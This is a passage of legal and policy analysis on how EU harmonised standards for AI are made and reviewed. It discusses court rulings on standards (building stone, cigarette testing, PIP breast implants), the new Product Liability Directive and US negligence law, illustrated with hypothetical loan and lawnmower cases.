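On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs its relationship with the European standards bodies. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and problems of access among the reasons for the change. At a hearing in March, reported by the EESC (2026), the head of the Commission's standards unit had already said that standards should be "public, free, and accessible" under the Court's rulings.

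The proposal would create public repositories for standards developed under EU law, so Elena would no longer need to request them. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that the proposal would set up an expert centre to steer standardisation. European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and face new rules on transparency and accountability. If these rules cover membership and minutes, they could achieve what the Ombudsman could only suggest, but the duty to involve civil society would not give it a vote.

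According to EUbusiness, the Commission wants interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is still being developed. This could reduce openness, because a company could gain a legal advantage from a text that has not gone through the whole procedure. Under the reasoning in *Public.Resource.Org*, a text with that effect should be free to read from the first day, and legislators would be wise to write this into the regulation.

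Organisations representing weaker interests want more from the revision. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS and two other business associations published on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. ANEC had warned, in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC, that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. Parliament and Council have not yet adopted the new regulation, so the 2012 rules still apply to the AI standards now in draft.

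### Should a private body make judgements about fundamental rights?

Harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with matters such as the strength of a ladder. The Commission has acknowledged that fundamental rights are a new challenge for this system. Anjinho wrote in her opening letter that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices", not only technical ones, about how companies should design and use high-risk systems. Critics argue that people whom voters can remove should make such choices. They add that the standards are voluntary mainly in name, because following them can be the only practical way to show compliance.

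Defenders reply that public authorities keep control through the Commission's review. Seven officials observe JTC 21 but have no vote and do not take part in the drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it had already judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. The Ombudsman was right to call this review meaningful.

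The Commission's check is weak on the hardest questions, such as how much remaining risk is acceptable, because it compares a standard with the Act, and the Act contains little on them. The Commission also says that it may not interfere with technical content that satisfies the law. But its checklist for harmonised standards is useful, because it requires text clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Officials who applied this requirement strictly to prEN 18228 would have to ask whether each company's own limit on wrong refusals is such a choice.

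Member states and the European Parliament can also file a formal objection after the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it rules on a challenge to its own approval. The public enquiry comes earlier and can stop a draft, as it did with the first version of EN 18286, but the national bodies decide whether an outsider's comment affects their vote.

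| Who could act for Elena | What they can do | Must they do it if she asks? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Refuse or restrict a citation, issue common specifications | No |
| Her government or the European Parliament | File a formal objection | No |
| Her national standards body | Comment and vote on drafts | No |
| ANEC, or ETUC if she is a worker | Send experts, give opinions, but not vote | No |
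| European Ombudsman | Investigate the Commission's conduct | No, but has to consider her complaint |

A standard that openly contradicts the AI Act is unlikely to survive these safeguards. They work much less well against a standard that fits the Act but settles an open question in favour of providers. Nobody listed in the table is required to raise that question on behalf of an affected person, and most of them would first have to notice it in a long technical text.

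A realistic division of labour would have elected institutions decide how much harm is tolerable and to whom, and committees work out how to measure it. Moving all the work to Parliament would not solve the problem, because legislators themselves left the acceptable level of risk open and are poorly placed to specify how an engineer should test a neural network. ANEC similarly wants standards to follow political decisions, the Commission to make clearer requests, and a permanent team of specialists from several disciplines to assess the results.

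The Commission could start by using its next request to CEN and CENELEC to ask for a maximum rate of wrong refusals in credit scoring, or at least for a rule that providers publish the rate they accept. Without such an instruction, a better balance on the committee would achieve only part of what the campaigners want. The drafts on risk and bias leave the most contested choices to the provider, and a committee with twice as many consumer experts could still agree to do the same.

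Until that changes, a consumer association's best chance of influencing these standards is to join its national standards body. Some non-profits already do this. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that representatives of SaferAI, which works on AI risk, attended a meeting as part of their national delegations. An association in that position can read the drafts and minutes and argue for a lower limit on wrong refusals before its country votes.

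## Gravel, cigarettes and breast implants: what courts let people do with a standard

A consumer association can try to improve a draft standard, but someone already harmed by an AI system may need a court. No court appears to have decided a claim for damages based on a technical standard for AI. Lawyers therefore reason from rulings about other products, especially those of the EU's Court of Justice on building stone, cigarettes and breast implants.

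### The stone under a Dublin youth centre

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, and laid its floors on 225 millimetres of crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. After completion, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. The builder spent 1.5 million euros on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt.

The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. Ireland's High Court found that stone taken from the building did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard, particularly because of its sulphur content. It held that Irish Asphalt had broken its contract, because Irish sales law requires goods to be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose.

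The Irish Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice several questions, two of which matter for AI. One was whether the builder could prove its case with tests carried out long after delivery, using a method other than the one in the standard. The other was whether a court has to presume that stone produced under the standard is fit for its purpose.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice first held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. Nobody has to follow the standard, but it has legal effects because it determines which products benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Court then decided both practical questions in the builder's favour. The Irish court did not have to follow the standard on how or when to test the stone, and the presumption did not apply to the contract dispute because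 its only purpose is to let products circulate freely in the EU.

A company can therefore be entitled to sell a product throughout the EU and still lose a lawsuit over it. Elena's bank could sue the software company over a scoring system that misreads incomes, even if the company had followed every cited standard. The bank could prove the fault by running new tests on its own applications. Elena has no contract with the software company, but the ruling would help her argue that following a standard does not by itself defeat a claim under national law.

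The software company could reply that the presumption might have a wider effect under the AI Act because the Act has a wider purpose. The Court relied on the purpose of the old construction directive, which it considered limited to removing obstacles to trade, whereas the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But a law's aim of protecting people is a poor reason to weaken their claims. The company has a better argument if Elena claims damages for a breach of the AI Act itself, because the court would then have to decide whether the company broke the Act, and the presumption might count.

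The ruling is less helpful to governments that want stricter rules. The Court of Justice repeated that member states may not impose additional requirements on construction products that meet a harmonised standard, a point on which Germany had lost a case in 2014. If the same principle applies to AI, Elena's government could not make credit-scoring companies pass a stricter national test before selling their systems, even though the standard itself is voluntary for companies.

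The judgment also led the European Commission to write guidance for officials who check harmonised standards, and to start publishing citations of those standards in the Official Journal's legislation series instead of its series for notices.

### Cigarette tests that the public could not freely read

EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. A 2014 directive requires manufacturers to measure these amounts with ISO methods. During the test, tiny holes in the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke, but smokers cover many of these holes with their lips and fingers. When the Dutch public health institute covered them, tar reached up to 26 times the official norm, according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

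In 2018, the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The authority refused, and the dispute went to a court in Rotterdam, which asked the Court of Justice whether the ISO methods were valid and binding.

According to a press release from the Court of Justice, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), EU legislators may make an ISO standard compulsory by referring to it in a law. Such a standard binds the general public only if the Official Journal has published the standard itself, and it had not published the ones in this case. Manufacturers were bound anyway, because they could obtain the official text from their national standards bodies. The Court also rejected the argument that the tobacco industry's part in writing the standards made the reference to them invalid.

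The Rotterdam court then ruled for the foundation, holding that the ISO method could not be enforced against it and was inconsistent with the directive, because the method did not sufficiently account for the covered holes. On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked the Court of Justice whether it mattered that the foundation had in fact had access to the standards.

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice answered that it did. According to its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), people must have free access to standards that an EU law of this kind makes compulsory, and the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation could not demand another test just because the Official Journal had not published the ISO text. The ruling, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), applies to "individuals who have had access to the content" of the official version.

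| Who is in court | Does the unpublished ISO method bind them? |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer that can get the text from its standards body | Yes, under the 2022 ruling |
| An association that has had access to the official text | Yes, under the 2026 ruling |
| Someone who has never had access | Probably not, but the 2026 ruling did not concern such a person |

The foundation's chair, Wanda de Kanter, called the result "incomprehensible and unjust", according to *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) on the foundation's own website, TabakNee. The foundation had to read the standard to explain what was wrong with it, and lost because it had access. But the opposite rule would also have been strange, since the same cigarette could pass or fail depending on what the complainant had read. The Court kept a single test and left legislators to improve it. TabakNee expects little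 from the final Dutch judgment and wants a better method in the next revision of the directive.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling and stressed that it leaves copyright in standards untouched.

The tobacco directive makes the ISO method compulsory, while a provider under the AI Act can ignore EN 18286 and prove compliance in another way. Elena therefore cannot use the cigarette rulings to hold the software company to that standard. The rulings matter more if the company uses a standard against her. She could object that the Official Journal published only the reference to EN 18286, and the company would answer that she can obtain the text free of charge since the ruling in *Public.Resource.Org*. The Court requires access to be "general" and "effective", and it is unclear whether having to ask the Commission for a copy meets that requirement.

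Elena may be better off while a weak standard remains voluntary. Suppose a standard requires credit-scoring systems to be tested only for income errors of up to 100 euros, but banks' income records are often off by 400. If EU law made that test compulsory, a consumer association with access to the text could not insist on a more realistic test, just as the foundation could not. While the test is voluntary, a judge can hear evidence about the larger errors and decide that the test was inadequate.

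### The company that certified the breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so many women looked for someone else to sue.

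TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body (the outside checker that EU law required) and had approved PIP's quality system. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, describe eight assessments at the PIP factory between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance and never physically inspected an implant or audited PIP's business records.

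Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed 40,000 euros from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty, because its checks were meant to help the manufacturer sell its products. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice whom the checks were meant to protect.

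According to the press release *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast implants* (2017), a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a product may break the rules, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients. Whether a patient can claim damages when a body fails in its duties depends on national law.

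The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It could not find, on the facts she presented, that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

#### Why French patients did better

French courts eventually reached the opposite result, although one appeal court had first sided with TÜV. The decisive evidence was how much gel PIP had bought. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that required it. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and the court considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

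TÜV had argued in its defence that ISO standards for auditors and quality systems called for periodic audits and samples, and that it had no reason to search further without signs of a problem. The court did not dispute that signs were necessary, but found that TÜV already had one. One of the standards TÜV cited, ISO 17021, is an earlier version of the standard that now governs certifiers of AI management systems.

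The French patients also benefited from differences in law and procedure. A German claimant who relies on the breach of a safety rule has to show that the rule protects people like her, whereas French law has no such requirement. French courts could draw on a criminal investigation, including the auditors' statements, while the German court based its decision on what Schmitt had submitted.

The two countries' courts also disagreed on what counts as harm. The first German court to hear Schmitt's case held that a mere risk of rupture was not enough, while French courts compensated the women for their anxiety. French law has since become more generous. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Cour de cassation confirmed that awareness of a high risk is enough to establish anxiety as harm.

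#### What TÜV had to pay

| Court | Claimants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toulon, 2013 | 1,599 patients | About €3,000 each, provisionally |
| Aix-en-Provence, 2015 | The same case | TÜV not liable |
| Cour de cassation, 2018 | The same case | 2015 ruling overturned |
| Aix-en-Provence, February 2021 | 13,456 women admitted, 6,205 rejected | €3,000 each, provisionally |
| Paris, May 2021 | About 2,500, several hundred of them rejected | €3,000 or €6,000 each, provisionally |
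| Aix-en-Provence, reported in February 2023 | 13 women | €7,000 to more than €37,000 each |

After the 2015 ruling, the women were supposed to repay the money. When the Cour de cassation overturned it, TÜV's lawyer said the company had paid 5.7 million euros in the case, the Jersey Evening Post reported. The case then went to the Paris Cour d'appel (2021), which awarded the second 3,000 euros only to women who had asked for it. It also limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

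The largest award came in February 2021. According to the court's own summary, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), the court rejected nearly a third of the claimants because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model. The other 13,456 were entitled to about 40 million euros in total, which the court described as an advance for anxiety. It ordered medical examinations to determine the rest of their compensation.

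The 13 women whose damages a court has since calculated received an average of 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). That is more than five times the advance but less than half of what Schmitt had demanded. If all 13,456 women received that average, TÜV would owe about 223 million euros, but the 13 may not be typical.

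Some of the women may receive nothing further. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation overturned part of one of the 2021 rulings because its dates contradicted each other. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for certificates going back to April 2001, yet found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. Women who received their implants before that audit now have a weaker case.

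#### Could someone sue an AI certifier?

A similar claim is possible where an outside body has to check an AI system, as with some biometric systems and medical devices. Suppose a company tells its certifier that an outside laboratory tests every new version of its software for errors. If the company's accounts show 20 new versions but only 12 laboratory invoices, a French court could expect the certifier to investigate. A German court might do the same if the claimant could produce the invoices.

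Elena's loan is a harder case. Providers of credit-scoring systems normally assess their own systems, so there may be no certifier to sue. If the software company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier was working under a private contract, not a law that protects borrowers. Elena would also need to prove which version of the system scored her. Thousands of PIP patients lost over a similar problem of proof, although an implant is far easier to identify than a software version that the company has since replaced.

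### The new Product Liability Directive

When the manufacturer is still in business, an injured person in the EU can usually sue it without proving carelessness. A 1985 directive introduced this strict liability, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Its successor, Directive 2024/2853, defines software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

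The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

- **Evidence:** if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
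- **Broken safety rules:** the court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- **Obvious malfunctions:** the same presumption applies if a product obviously malfunctions during normal use.
- **Complex products:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely.

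The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

#### An injury from a robot lawnmower

Suppose Elena visits a neighbour who has just bought a robot lawnmower. Its AI camera is supposed to stop the blades when a person comes near, but it does not recognise her foot in a green rubber boot, and the blades injure her. She pays 4,000 euros for treatment and loses 6,000 euros in wages over three months.

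Elena can sue the manufacturer even though she did not buy the mower. If a separate company supplied the defective camera software, she can sue that company too. She can claim the full 10,000 euros, as well as compensation for pain if her country's law provides for it. She would first show the court that her claim is plausible, for example with her medical records and the neighbour's account. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose its test results. If they show that it tested the camera only on people in ordinary shoes, Elena would have the sort of information she could not get about her loan.

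Breaking a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption of a defect. A manufacturer that skipped a recommended test with different footwear may still have met the law in another way. Elena can use the omission as evidence, but to get the presumption she has to show a breach of a mandatory rule, such as a requirement in EU machinery law that guards against contact with moving blades. A breach of the rules on noise labels would not help her, because those rules do not protect against foot injuries.

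Following a standard does not excuse the manufacturer either. The directive protects a manufacturer if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but a voluntary standard is not a legal requirement. A harmonised standard could still make Elena's case harder, because the manufacturer could argue that its mower is presumed to meet machinery law and that she therefore has not shown the breach she needs for her own presumption. *James Elliott* suggests that the manufacturer's presumption does not apply in a private lawsuit, but that case concerned a sales contract. Even if the manufacturer won this point, Elena could try to prove the defect directly or rely on the obvious malfunction.

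The rules that apply could also depend on the date. If the manufacturer delivered the mower to a shop in November 2026, the 1985 directive applies, even if the neighbour bought it the following spring.

#### A loan refused through bias

Suppose that Elena's bank buys a new scoring system in 2027, and that the system wrongly marks down women with irregular incomes. She borrows elsewhere and pays 1,500 euros more in interest. Her claim would probably fail, even though the system is a product, its developer is a manufacturer, and her loss is real.

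The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Extra interest is a purely financial loss, and the directive's introductory text states that financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability under it.

| | Lawnmower injury | Biased loan refusal |
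|---|---|---|
| Is the AI system a product? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the directive cover the harm? | Yes, physical injury and the resulting lost wages | Probably not, purely financial loss and discrimination |
| Can Elena get evidence under the directive? | Yes, if her claim is plausible | Probably not, because she has no claim under it |
| What else could she use? | National liability law | Equality, consumer credit and data protection law |

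Elena's lawyer might try to fit the refusal into one of the recognised categories of harm. Depression would count if a doctor diagnosed it, but Elena would still have to show that the scoring system was unsafe and caused the illness. The lawyer could also argue that the wrong income figure was corrupted data, though this is unlikely to work because the bank was using the data professionally and may simply have recorded it incorrectly.

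A reasonable argument for this limit is that a manufacturer liable without fault for every financial consequence of its software could face claims from huge numbers of people, and insurers would find the risk hard to price. But the limit does not depend on how serious the harm is. If the lawnmower wrecked Elena's 200-euro bicycle, she could claim for it, since the new directive dropped the old 500-euro minimum for property damage. She cannot claim 1,500 euros in extra interest, even if the same fault affected hundreds of other applicants.

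#### The directive that would have helped with the loan

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 was meant to help with claims like this one. It would have covered fault-based claims for any harm that national law compensates, which could include discrimination. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output.

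Suppose Elena had shown that the software company ignored a legal duty to check its training data for bias. She would normally also have to prove that this failure led to her low score, which is very difficult with a neural network. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed the connection, and the company would have had to disprove it. But the proposal would not have given her a new right to damages, so in a country that does not compensate purely financial loss in such cases, she would still have received nothing.

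The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, criticised the withdrawal. The two laws are enough in the lawnmower case, but neither gives Elena a claim for damages over a biased loan refusal.

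### Standards as evidence of carelessness

In US negligence cases, following a voluntary standard is generally evidence of care and ignoring one is evidence of carelessness, but neither decides the case. Breaking a safety statute is more serious, because in many states an unexcused violation counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows why a company cannot rely entirely on common practice. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have made them seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held these tugs' owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

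A claimant can also use common practice against a defendant. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when the glass door of his bathtub enclosure shattered. He presented evidence that builders had used safety glass in such places for years, and that safety organisations had warned against ordinary glass. New York's highest court accepted that a jury could find the landlord negligent on this evidence, but said the jury must also consider whether the practice itself was reasonable.

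German courts treat standards in a similar way. In a 1998 case about noise between neighbouring homes, the Federal Court of Justice described the standards of the German institute DIN as private recommendations rather than legal rules. They may reflect good practice or fall behind it. A builder who met the DIN limit could therefore still have done defective work.

Standards can matter less when the person suing does not have to prove carelessness. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a carpenter fell through a mobile scaffold and sued the manufacturer for a defective design. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the manufacturer could not tell the jury that the scaffold met industry standards, because strict liability concerns the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. Other states allow such evidence.

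If the lawnmower had injured Elena in the United States, she could sue for negligence and tell the jury that the manufacturer had ignored a published test for recognising people. The manufacturer could reply that it had used a better test. If the manufacturer had followed the standard, Elena could still argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry was testing too little. A negligence claim over her refused loan would again be harder to win, because the loss is purely financial, and she would do better to sue for discrimination.

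How much a standard helps either side depends on how precise it is. If a standard required the blades to stop within half a second of a person coming within a metre, a jury could compare the mower's test results with those figures. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets the organisation choose its own threshold. A manufacturer could truthfully testify that it had followed the draft, and Elena's lawyer would have to ask which threshold it chose, when it chose it, and how often it had been willing to let the mower miss a foot.
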